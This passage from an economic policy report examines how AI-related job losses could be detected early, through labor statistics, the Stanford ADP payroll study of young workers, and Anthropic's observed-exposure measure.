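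A second objection is that money reserved for a possible crisis cannot help people who are hungry now. CERF replies that it doesn't need to hold the full amount in cash, because it designs its triggers for events that happen about once every three to five years. In November 2025, it had committed $124.7 million across 25 schemes. If between a fifth and a third of that came due in an average year, it would need $25 million to $42 million. By mid-November, it had paid out $38 million.

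This works only if the crises are mostly independent. El Niño can cause droughts and floods on several continents in the same year, and if every trigger were met, the payments would use about 30% of CERF's expected income for 2025. CERF is looking into insurance for such years. Insurance would protect its budget, but CERF would have to pay premiums, and if the insurance relied on an index, CERF would face the same basis risk as Malawi.

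The El Niño of 2026 is testing this approach. In July, the UN's relief chief said that CERF was ready to spend up to $100 million and had already allocated more than $20 million to anticipatory action in six countries, according to allAfrica's *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* (2026). Arete News' *U.N. releases $50M as extreme El Niño threatens 50M with hunger* (2026) reported a further $50 million in October, or one dollar for each person at risk. By early November, donors had covered only a fifth of the cost, according to *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026). Money agreed in advance can start a response on time, but at this scale most of the funding still depends on donors deciding to pay after the warning.

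## What official labor statistics can see, and how soon

A trigger for AI job losses would need a number that arrives early enough to act on, as the river forecast did in Bangladesh. The United States publishes a lot of labor data, most of it from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau. But the government collects this data to guide interest rates, run unemployment insurance and follow the economy as a whole. Detecting one technology's effect on particular occupations is a new use for it.

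*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech 2026) concludes that federal data cannot yet establish whether AI is changing the labor market. The table draws mainly on that paper and on *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026).

| Source | Frequency | Delay | Occupational detail | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly | Days | None in the national weekly totals | People who cannot or do not claim, such as contractors and most new graduates |
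| Current Population Survey (CPS), of households | Monthly | About 3 weeks | Yes, but the sample is too small for many occupations | Changes in small groups, such as young programmers |
| Payroll survey, of employers | Monthly | About 3 weeks, with later revisions | None, only industry | The self-employed and, at first, new businesses |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Monthly | About 5 weeks | None, only industry | Which occupations are gaining or losing openings |
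| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Quarterly | 5–6 months | None, only industry | Contractors and the self-employed |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Quarterly | 4–9 months | None, only industry | Contractors and the self-employed |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yearly | 6–12 months | The most detailed | The self-employed, and any change between surveys |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, on firms' use of AI | Every two weeks | Under a month | None | How heavily firms use AI, and what happens to their workers |

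Some of the delays are uncertain. Beech puts the delay at four to six months for the data behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, while Goldschlag puts it at about nine. MishTalk's *Hoot of the Day* notes that Quarterly Census figures for the first quarter of 2025 came out in September.

### Fast or detailed, but not both

The number of customer service representatives, who are highly exposed to AI, fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to a Daily Herald report on the annual occupation survey. BLS did not publish that figure until May 2026. A job lost in June 2025 would first show up in the figures for May 2026, which on the same schedule would come out in spring 2027, almost two years after the layoff.

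The same release covered 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that their combined employment fell 0.2% over the year, while total employment grew 0.8%. The 18 include medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers were growing fast, so the other 17 together did worse than the combined figure suggests. These differences are visible only because the release gives figures for individual occupations.

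The CPS comes out within weeks, but the fall in customer service jobs would have been hard to detect in it. Goldschlag puts its sample at a little over 65,000 households. If 69% of them respond and each has about 1.3 workers or job-seekers, the survey covers some 58,000 of these people in a month, of whom about 900 would be customer service representatives. A 4.8% fall would lower that number by 43. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two independent samples about three times in ten. Averaging several months reduces the noise but adds delay.

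The problem is worse for smaller groups. Goldschlag calls the CPS inappropriate for studying a group such as programmers aged 22 to 25, so researchers have turned to private payroll companies for data on that group.

Unemployment insurance claims are the fastest source, and a state that records claimants' occupations can quickly track claims by occupation, as California does. But Beech notes that in some years, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates, most unemployed people did not apply for benefits. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) should be better for detecting when employers stop hiring, because it counts hires, quits and layoffs separately. But it reports these counts by industry, not occupation, so a fall in hiring at banks could mean they are hiring fewer tellers or fewer software developers.

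Online job postings are a partial exception to the trade-off. The National Labor Exchange, a database run by state workforce agencies and an employers' association, updates its postings daily, and researchers can sort them by occupation. But postings miss jobs that people get through personal contacts, and employers sometimes advertise jobs they never intend to fill. Beech cites an analysis that put these "ghost jobs" at 18% to 22% of online listings in 2024. Postings can show that employers want fewer junior accountants, but not how many have lost work.

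Goldschlag's main proposal for better detail is to add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The indicators come from the wage records that employers send to state unemployment insurance systems, so they cover millions of workers instead of a sample. The Census Bureau could match the wage records to the occupations people list on their tax returns, or states could require employers to report occupations, as Washington already does. Either method would show which occupations are losing workers and whether the cause is fewer hires or more departures. Because the data would be delayed by up to nine months, they would be more useful for checking an earlier alarm than for raising one.

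### Reading the November 2026 jobs report

US unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, the latest figure, but the labor force also shrank by about 178,000 people (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). If all of them had been looking for work and had given up, that alone would have lowered the rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Some probably retired or left for other reasons, but graduates who give up looking for work also stop being counted as unemployed, so a warning system should also track the share of young people with jobs.

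The payroll survey showed a loss of 6,000 jobs, where analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. One economist whom Rainey quotes still called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that nearly everyone who wants a job has one, while others were alarmed. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the survey's margin of error as about 130,000 jobs. The reported loss therefore gives little support to either view.

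BLS also cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that most of this came from September, where a gain of 60,000 became a gain of 3,000. Suppose a government had agreed to expand job-search help whenever monthly growth fell below 50,000. The September figure published in November would not have triggered the expansion, but the one published in December would have. Anyone designing a trigger therefore has to specify which estimate counts. Using the first estimate allows a response two months sooner but causes more false alarms and misses.

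In poorer countries, the unemployment rate would be an even weaker signal. Many people there work informally, without a contract or payroll record, and few could claim unemployment benefits, so those who lose their income usually cannot afford to spend months looking for another job. A freelance translator in Nairobi who loses her clients to AI and starts selling vegetables still counts as employed, though she may earn far less. Famine analysts are better at detecting this kind of loss because they ask where households get their income and what a day's work will buy. Official surveys in the United States also miss some informal work. GAO found that people do not always report gig work in the CPS, although this may have little effect on the total employment count.

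### Why the figures change

BLS revises the payroll figures because many employers answer late. Manning and Mance explain in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that BLS has only 9 to 16 days to collect responses before preparing its first estimate. In 2024, according to GAO, responses covered about 60% of the survey on average by the first release and about 90% by the third. Each year BLS also corrects its figures against unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs.

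The estimate of job growth for July 2023 shows how long this can take:

| Published | Estimated job growth in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 |
| September 2023 | 157,000 |
| October 2023 | 236,000 |
| February 2024 | 184,000 |
| February 2025 | 148,000 |

Recent annual corrections have been large. BLS lowered its count of jobs in March 2024 by 0.4%, then the biggest correction since 2009, and its count for March 2025 by 0.5%.

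The payroll survey cannot immediately pick up businesses that open or close. New businesses take seven to nine months to appear on the list from which BLS draws its sample, and it takes at least a year to start collecting data from them. Businesses that have closed rarely respond. BLS fills the gap with a model based on past openings and closures, which works well in stable times but can be badly wrong in a sudden downturn, as it was in the recession of 2007–09. If AI drove many small translation or design firms out of business within a few months, the first payroll estimates would probably understate the losses. BLS changed the model in February 2026 to reduce such errors.

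### Fewer answers and a missing month

GAO found that response rates fell from 87% to 69% for the CPS and from 62% to 42% for the payroll survey between 2015 and 2025. The JOLTS response rate fell further, from 68% in 2014 to about 33% a decade later, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

With fewer survey responses, small changes in unemployment are harder to detect. BLS used to require the CPS to be precise enough for a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate to be statistically significant. In April 2025 it relaxed this to 0.3 points. In today's labor force, that raises the smallest change the survey must reliably detect from about 345,000 people to about 520,000. If half a million people in exposed occupations lost their jobs in a month, the rise in unemployment might not be statistically significant that month, even if all of them were looking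 for work.

People who stop answering may also differ from those who continue. The studies GAO reviewed found that this had little effect on the estimated unemployment rate, but none of them covered the years after 2021. Twelve of the 14 experts GAO interviewed still considered the jobs report accurate enough for economic policy and business decisions. Their view is reassuring about the report's original purpose, but much less so about its accuracy for small groups of workers exposed to AI.

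The United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the CPS that month. BLS did not try to reconstruct the answers afterwards. Employers could look up their October payrolls, but households would have had to remember whether they had worked or looked for work in a particular week. When the survey resumed in November, its response rate was 64%, the lowest in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. A missing month does limited harm when unemployment changes slowly, but in a rapid shock like that of spring 2020, it could leave officials without a national unemployment rate while they were deciding what to do.

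A planned online version of the CPS might bring in more responses starting in 2027, but BLS and Census officials told GAO that funding problems could delay it. The agencies also have less outside advice because the government eliminated three advisory committees in 2025, including one that had been advising on modernizing the CPS.

### The dismissal of the commissioner

In August 2025, President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after what HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI’s impact* (2025) called several disappointing jobs reports. He accused her of rigging the data but gave no evidence, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Economists across the political spectrum warned that such interference could undermine trust in the figures.

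The acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, blames the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) loss of credibility on a large downward revision published after the 2024 election. But BLS has combined monthly revisions with annual corrections since 1982. Some are large because responses arrive late and new businesses are hard to count. BLS could better protect its credibility by publishing the likely size of revisions with every first estimate, so that people would be less likely to mistake an ordinary correction for manipulation.

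The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, as commissioner a year later. In December 2026 the agency reported a job loss and revised its earlier estimates down on schedule, which is some evidence that it can still publish bad news. A less visible risk is that officials become cautious, as IPC working groups seem to have done, because anyone who has to declare that AI is destroying jobs will know what happened to McEntarfer.

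### Official measures of AI exposure and use

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began publishing its own ranking of occupations by exposure to AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. TechInformed reported that BLS built the ranking from five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do, and two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The very high exposure group has 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives.

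The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' official AI-exposure categories give trackers a common alternative to the competing exposure scores. California's Employment Development Department said it was working to combine the state's employment data with measures like these in *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*.

Like the older exposure scores, the categories do not distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them, and BLS warns against reading them as forecasts of job losses. The categories are also relative, so the ranking could stay the same even if AI became able to do twice as much in every occupation. A warning system would need a separate measure of how far AI's abilities had advanced.

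The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes ten-year employment projections, but they are not designed to detect sudden changes. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency assumes technology will progress much as it has in the past and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. BLS projects a loss of 141,800 customer service jobs, about 5%, between 2025 and 2035. The annual survey had already found a loss nearly as large in the year to May 2025. That one-year loss does not prove the projection wrong, since employers may have been cutting costs or moving calls abroad. But a similar loss the following year would be a good reason to revise the projection before the next annual update.

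Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms in its business survey whether they used AI to produce goods and services, and about 10% said they did. The bureau then broadened the question to "any business function", and the share rose to 17%. A warning set to trigger at a five-point rise in AI use would have gone off because of the new wording. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78% across other surveys and spending data, depending partly on the definition, according to Goldschlag.

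More than 95% of firms in the Census survey reported no effect of AI on their number of workers, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. This is evidence against widespread cuts by early 2026. But each firm counts once regardless of size, so a few large employers could cut many jobs without changing the percentages much. The Census Bureau holds wage records that would show what happened to employment at firms that adopted AI, but it does not link them to the survey answers. Linking them would be one of the most useful improvements, because it would rely on recorded jobs instead of managers' opinions of AI's effects.

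### Bills and voluntary data deals

In a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget, Congress told BLS to track AI's economic effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement", according to FAI's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). Several bills would go further.

Senator Jim Banks introduced the bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would have the Labor Department set up an AI research hub, track workers as they move between affected jobs and develop benchmarks for which tasks AI could automate. It would also add questions about AI at work to federal surveys. The bill would encourage companies to share data on their use of AI and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Banks and his Democratic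 co-sponsor, John Hickenlooper, were still seeking support for it at a Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026.

Banks also co-sponsored a related bill, S. 4742, which went to the Senate's labor committee in June. A House committee has advanced the AWARE Act, which would have BLS compile statistics on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*.

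Witnesses at the July hearing mostly played down the risk of mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said the early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI, and that the data on young workers pointed more to slower hiring than to layoffs. She asked Congress to link business surveys to hiring and wages and to add occupations to wage records, much as Goldschlag proposes. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organization in Indianapolis, was more worried that AI would remove the jobs where people gain experience.

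A bipartisan group of senators has also suggested asking employers how many of their hires and layoffs are due to AI. Goldschlag thinks such questions could help for a few years if BLS added them to JOLTS. After that, firms would struggle to separate AI's effects from those of their other changes. This is a good reason to start asking now, even with imperfect wording.

Sonderling told Axios that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies already sharing data with the Labor Department, ahead of legislation, and promised to publish the findings. "The government does not have the data," he said. AI companies can see which businesses buy their products and often how those businesses use them, but not whether they then cut staff. Goldschlag suggests that statistical agencies match AI companies' customer lists to employment records under strict privacy rules. The agencies could then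 compare firms that bought AI with similar firms that did not.

That comparison could still mislead, because a firm already planning cuts may be more likely to buy AI. The companies can also stop sharing data when the numbers become embarrassing. Voluntary data could help explain a rise in job losses, but the indicators that trigger an alarm should come from records employers have to file.

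## Payroll records and young workers: the Stanford study

Official surveys reach too few young workers in any one occupation to show quickly whether employers have stopped hiring them. Payroll companies have records on far more people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell among people aged 22 to 25 but held steady or grew among older workers.

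Coal miners used to carry canaries because gas killed the birds before it harmed people. The paper's title suggests that young workers might likewise show the effects of AI before anyone else. A fall in young workers' employment can serve as a warning only if it is visible early, AI is a large part of the cause, and wider job losses tend to follow.

### What the records cover

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. The study uses only firms with records in every month of the period and counts only full-time employees, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. The 2025 version included 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month, while the Current Population Survey (CPS) reached about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

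The economists sort workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over. They also rank occupations by the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues and divide them into fifths, or quintiles. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and construction labourers and cleaners are in the least exposed.

About 30% of the records have no job title. The latest version fills many of these gaps with the same worker's earlier or later title. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022 with the gaps filled, and 8% lower without. A trigger set at a 10% fall would therefore have gone off only with the gaps filled.

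### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

Young software developers often work at technology firms, which may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. A simple comparison of occupations could blame AI for those firms' troubles. The 2025 versions of the study therefore compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, using this regression for each age group:

log(expected employment) = γ(q, t) + α(f, q) + β(f, t)

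Here f is the firm, q the exposure quintile and t the month. The terms mean:

- α(f, q) is the firm's usual level of employment in that quintile.
- β(f, t) is any change that month that affects all the quintiles at the firm in the same proportion.
- γ(q, t) is how much employment in the quintile has changed since October 2022, compared with the least exposed quintile at the same firm.

The economists use a Poisson regression, a method for counts, because firms sometimes employ nobody in a group and zero has no logarithm.

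Suppose a firm employs 50 young people in its most exposed jobs and 20 in its least exposed. If it cuts both by a fifth, to 40 and 16, β accounts for the change and γ is zero. If it cuts only the most exposed jobs, to 40, then γ is log(40/50), or −0.22.

The August 2025 version estimated the coefficient γ at −0.12 for the most exposed young workers and reported a 13% relative decline. The November 2025 version estimated it at −0.15 and reported 16%. A coefficient of −0.15 means a relative decline of about 14%, while 16% is how much the exposed group would have to grow to catch up.

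This design rules out many false explanations, but it can also remove real effects of AI. If a translation agency lost half its business to AI and halved its whole staff, β would absorb the loss. The regression also leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers in the age group, and cuts at those firms might look different.

### What a 19% gap means

In the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) switched their headline measure to a simpler comparison that does not adjust for firms. After they improved their matching of job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimates still pointed to a decline but were more sensitive to the choice of method.

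| Version | Data through | Comparison | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Most and least exposed fifths, within firms | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Most and least exposed fifths, within firms | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths and the other three, across all firms | 19% |

These figures are not directly comparable because the measure changed. By the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

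Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been about 110, so the shortfall is about 19%.

The 19% is a relative decline, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. A relative decline can occur even when the number of exposed jobs has not fallen. Meng and Chen's *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* found a relative fall of about 12% in CPS data for July 2025 to September 2026, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed. The relative fall occurred because employment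 grew among young people in other jobs and among older workers in exposed jobs.

Young people who move from exposed to less exposed occupations also count twice in the comparison, because they lower one total and raise the other. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten of them become care workers instead of customer service representatives. The totals are now 90 and 110, so the exposed total is 18% lower, though nobody is out of work. This probably does not explain most of the Stanford result, because young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10%, which was typical of other age groups.

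The opposite error, missing a real decline, is more dangerous for a warning system. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study's main results every month, showed in July 2026 that young women's employment had fallen over the past year by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Since November 2022, their employment had fallen by an average of 4.5% a year in the most exposed fifth and risen by 1.3% a year in the least exposed, a gap of 5.8 points. The gap narrowed because young women's employment was now falling in the least exposed jobs too. An alarm based only on the gap would have indicated less danger as their prospects got worse.

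### Fewer hires, not more firings

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop has been at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, likewise found that layoffs were not the main cause and that fewer people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce. Unemployment claims would therefore miss most of the decline.

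The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works on it with the model (collaboration). Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both kinds of use. Where automation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. This difference shrank steadily with age. Collaboration had no significant relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

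They suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks but complements knowledge they gain through experience. That would explain the age pattern better than interest rates would. But Meng and Chen's similar comparison in the CPS was too imprecise to confirm the difference between the two kinds of use.

### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues found that the outlook for exposed workers began to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The Stanford data also show that during the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points.

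Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the end of the pandemic boom. By November 2022, the exposed occupations were back to roughly their 2018–19 position, but the decline continued for more than three years. This is good evidence that the end of a temporary boom doesn't explain the whole decline, since its effect should have stopped once the occupations returned to their earlier position. However, the pandemic also began lasting changes, such as remote work and disrupted schooling, that could still be reducing demand for young workers.

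The start date is also uncertain. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Stanford economists acknowledged that the decline within firms became significant only in 2024. They said other factors probably explained at least part of the earlier falls.

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found a faster response in government records. Tucker, who works at the Census Bureau, used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to compare groups of workers by industry and state. Hires of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these groups fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their employment fell 12% over the next ten quarters, after statistical adjustment, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Because two large sets of employer records agree, the decline is unlikely to be just a quirk of ADP's clients. However, an immediate drop is hard to attribute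 to AI, because few employers could have reorganized their work around a new chatbot within weeks.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

Another possible cause is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. In a 2026 paper for EIG, a US policy research group, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet questioned whether AI caused the decline. The Stanford economists tested the effect of interest rates at their suggestion. The table shows how the study's estimate changes when the economists account for differences between occupations. Each figure is the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth compared with the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026.

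| What the comparison accounts for | Relative change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Accounting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the results. Occupations that depend heavily on rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on software firms. Tucker tested this differently and found that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked, so interest rates probably explain some of the decline but not most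 of it.

The evidence on remote work conflicts. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work could explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in exposed jobs. The Stanford economists applied the same method, as closely as possible, to ADP data and still found that AI exposure predicted a decline. The two teams define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, which may explain some of the disagreement.

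Education is a more serious problem for the study, because adjusting for it halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9. Exposed jobs mostly employ graduates, while graduates make up at most 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. The authors reply that AI may have its effect through education, since it is good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. They treat the two estimates as a range.

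In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so problems specific to graduates cannot fully explain the pattern. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and differed only slightly by exposure, as one would expect if something besides AI were also hurting young graduates.

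### Similar falls in 2001 and 2008–09

Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to recessions long before generative AI. They used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators for 21 states and compared workers aged 22–24 with those aged 35–44. This table converts their estimates to percentages. Each period runs from just before the downturn or ChatGPT's release to about three years later.

| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period, to late 2025 |
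|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative fall for the young in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |

The relative fall, which compares all four groups, is almost the same each time, so an alarm based on that number alone could not distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by an ordinary recession.

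The other rows show that older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier periods. This time their employment appears to have grown slightly, though that estimate is imprecise, and total employment grew too. Meng and Chen also calculated the relative change for 30 periods without a recession, and the recent fall was about twice as large as nearly all of them. A large fall for young workers in exposed jobs, without a recession or losses for their older colleagues, would be a more specific sign of AI than the gap alone, though two recessions are too few to tell how much more specific.

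The Stanford researchers cannot repeat this test because their panel starts in 2018. They respond to a related argument, that any general slowdown in hiring will hit exposed young workers hardest because so many of them are looking for a first job after college. They say firms have cut hiring by more than this would explain, and they find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

### Whether employers that use AI hire fewer juniors

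If AI is the cause, young workers should do worse at employers that use it more. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this with Danish records. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), they found the same pattern by age as in the United States, but changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI.

This is the strongest evidence against an AI explanation, because it is based on employers' behaviour and not just on exposure scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that studies of adoption have several weaknesses. Employers may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. A firm that uses AI may also take business from one that does not, leaving both with fewer juniors. Employers' encouragement to use chatbots is also an imperfect measure of adoption, since people use them without being told to. These objections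 are reasonable, but they would make an AI effect hard to disprove, and so far they are mostly possibilities.

US studies have found both decreases and increases in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job postings to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopters' advertisements for junior jobs also increasingly omitted tasks that AI can do. Baird and co-authors found that firms adopting the AI assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

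Firms choose whether to adopt AI, which could bias both results. A firm already planning cuts may buy AI, and a firm expanding its software team may buy Copilot for the new recruits.

The Stanford economists cannot check this with their own data because ADP hides the identity of each firm, so they compared states instead. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell about 19% in the states that use Claude most for their size, and it fell least in the states that use Claude least. That fits an AI effect, but states with heavy AI use may also have more technology firms that were shrinking anyway.

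### How far the results apply outside ADP

The study's firms are larger than average and include too many manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. The sample also leaves out firms that closed. Employment at the sampled firms grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the official growth rate.

The authors checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, which was not significantly different from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the two sources was in education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew much faster than other jobs in the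 survey data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of this.

The payroll figures therefore seem reliable for office work at established firms, but not for the whole economy. Some of the missing young workers may have joined small or new businesses outside the sample.

### How well the young work as an early warning

The ADP data are available quickly. The revision with data through June 2026 came out on 12 August, while the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the closest official alternative, take months longer. Payroll records also seem to have shown the decline before the household survey (CPS) did. The Stanford gap had reached 15% by July 2025, while Meng and Chen found almost no relative fall in the CPS on average from November 2022 to June 2025. The decline became clear in the CPS only in the following months. Some of this difference in timing may reflect ADP's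 unusual mix of firms.

Nobody knows how soon, if ever, job losses will spread from young workers to everyone else. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, workers over 35 show no comparable gap, and the dashboard shows only muted signs of one for workers aged 26 to 34. Wider losses might follow as AI improves. But if experience protects older workers, as the Stanford economists suggest, the losses might stay among the young and would not be an early warning for other workers.

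A government should therefore treat the decline first as harm to young people. Help with finding a first job would be useful whether the cause is AI, interest rates or remote work, so the government can offer it before economists agree on the cause. Extending benefits to experienced workers because of this indicator alone would be much harder to justify.

The study is also a fragile basis for a public alarm because ADP owns the data. Outsiders can download results by occupation but not the underlying records. ADP may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information, and it helps fund the Stanford lab. There is no sign that it has influenced the findings, but it could end the arrangement, as the United States temporarily did with FEWS NET. The government records Tucker uses are a useful check. They come out more slowly, but employers have to file the data behind them, and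 other researchers can repeat the analysis.

### Stanford's AI Economic Indicators

In 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a set of public trackers, the AI Economic Indicators, which includes the Canaries dashboard. At launch, the dashboard covered 25,000 firms that had employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. Since then, young workers' employment had fallen 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment had grown 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

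Monthly updates make the study much more useful for early warning, because a reader can see whether the gap is still widening without waiting for another paper. But the dashboard includes only firms with continuous records over a five-year window that moves forward each month. The set of firms therefore changes, and by the end of 2027 the window will no longer include November 2022. Anyone who ties a trigger to the dashboard would need to save each release and agree on a new starting point before then.

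The Adoption Monitor collects surveys of how many people and firms use AI. The third part, the Transformation Tracker, follows 12 national indicators for signs that AI is causing explosive economic growth, and grades each by published rules. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

A job-loss alert needs fixed grading rules, but these grades do not separate the effects of AI from other causes either. One of the two "strong" indicators is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which was rising long before ChatGPT. The dashboard for young workers measures the harm more directly, but it has no grades, and no one has agreed to act when it reaches a particular level.

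## Anthropic's tracker and what its null results leave open

Anthropic's tracker follows unemployment in the occupations where people already use AI for much of the work, whereas the Stanford study follows employment in the occupations that AI could affect most. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) reported no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since ChatGPT's release. This null result is reassuring only if the test would have detected serious job losses, but AI could have put several hundred thousand people out of work without changing the result.

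### How observed exposure works

Massenkoff and McCrory start with the tasks that O\*NET lists for about 800 occupations. A task counts towards observed exposure only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as something a language model could speed up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The March version used records from August and November 2025.

Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely get full weight, and tasks that they work on together with Claude get half. An occupation's score is the average across all its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Here is the calculation for an invented insurance clerk:

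| Task | Share of working time | Could a language model speed it up? | Use of Claude for this task | Weight | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims in a database | 30% | Yes | Common, automated | 1 | 30% |
| Writing to customers | 20% | Yes | Common, with a person involved | 0.5 | 10% |
| Checking claims against policies | 40% | Yes | Rare | 0 | 0% |
| Opening and filing paper mail | 10% | No | None | 0 | 0% |

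The clerk's observed exposure is 40%, although a language model could speed up 90% of the work. If insurers began using Claude to check claims automatically, the score would double to 80% even if AI became no more capable. The measure is attractive for early warning mainly because it responds to such changes in use, which would not affect older exposure scores.

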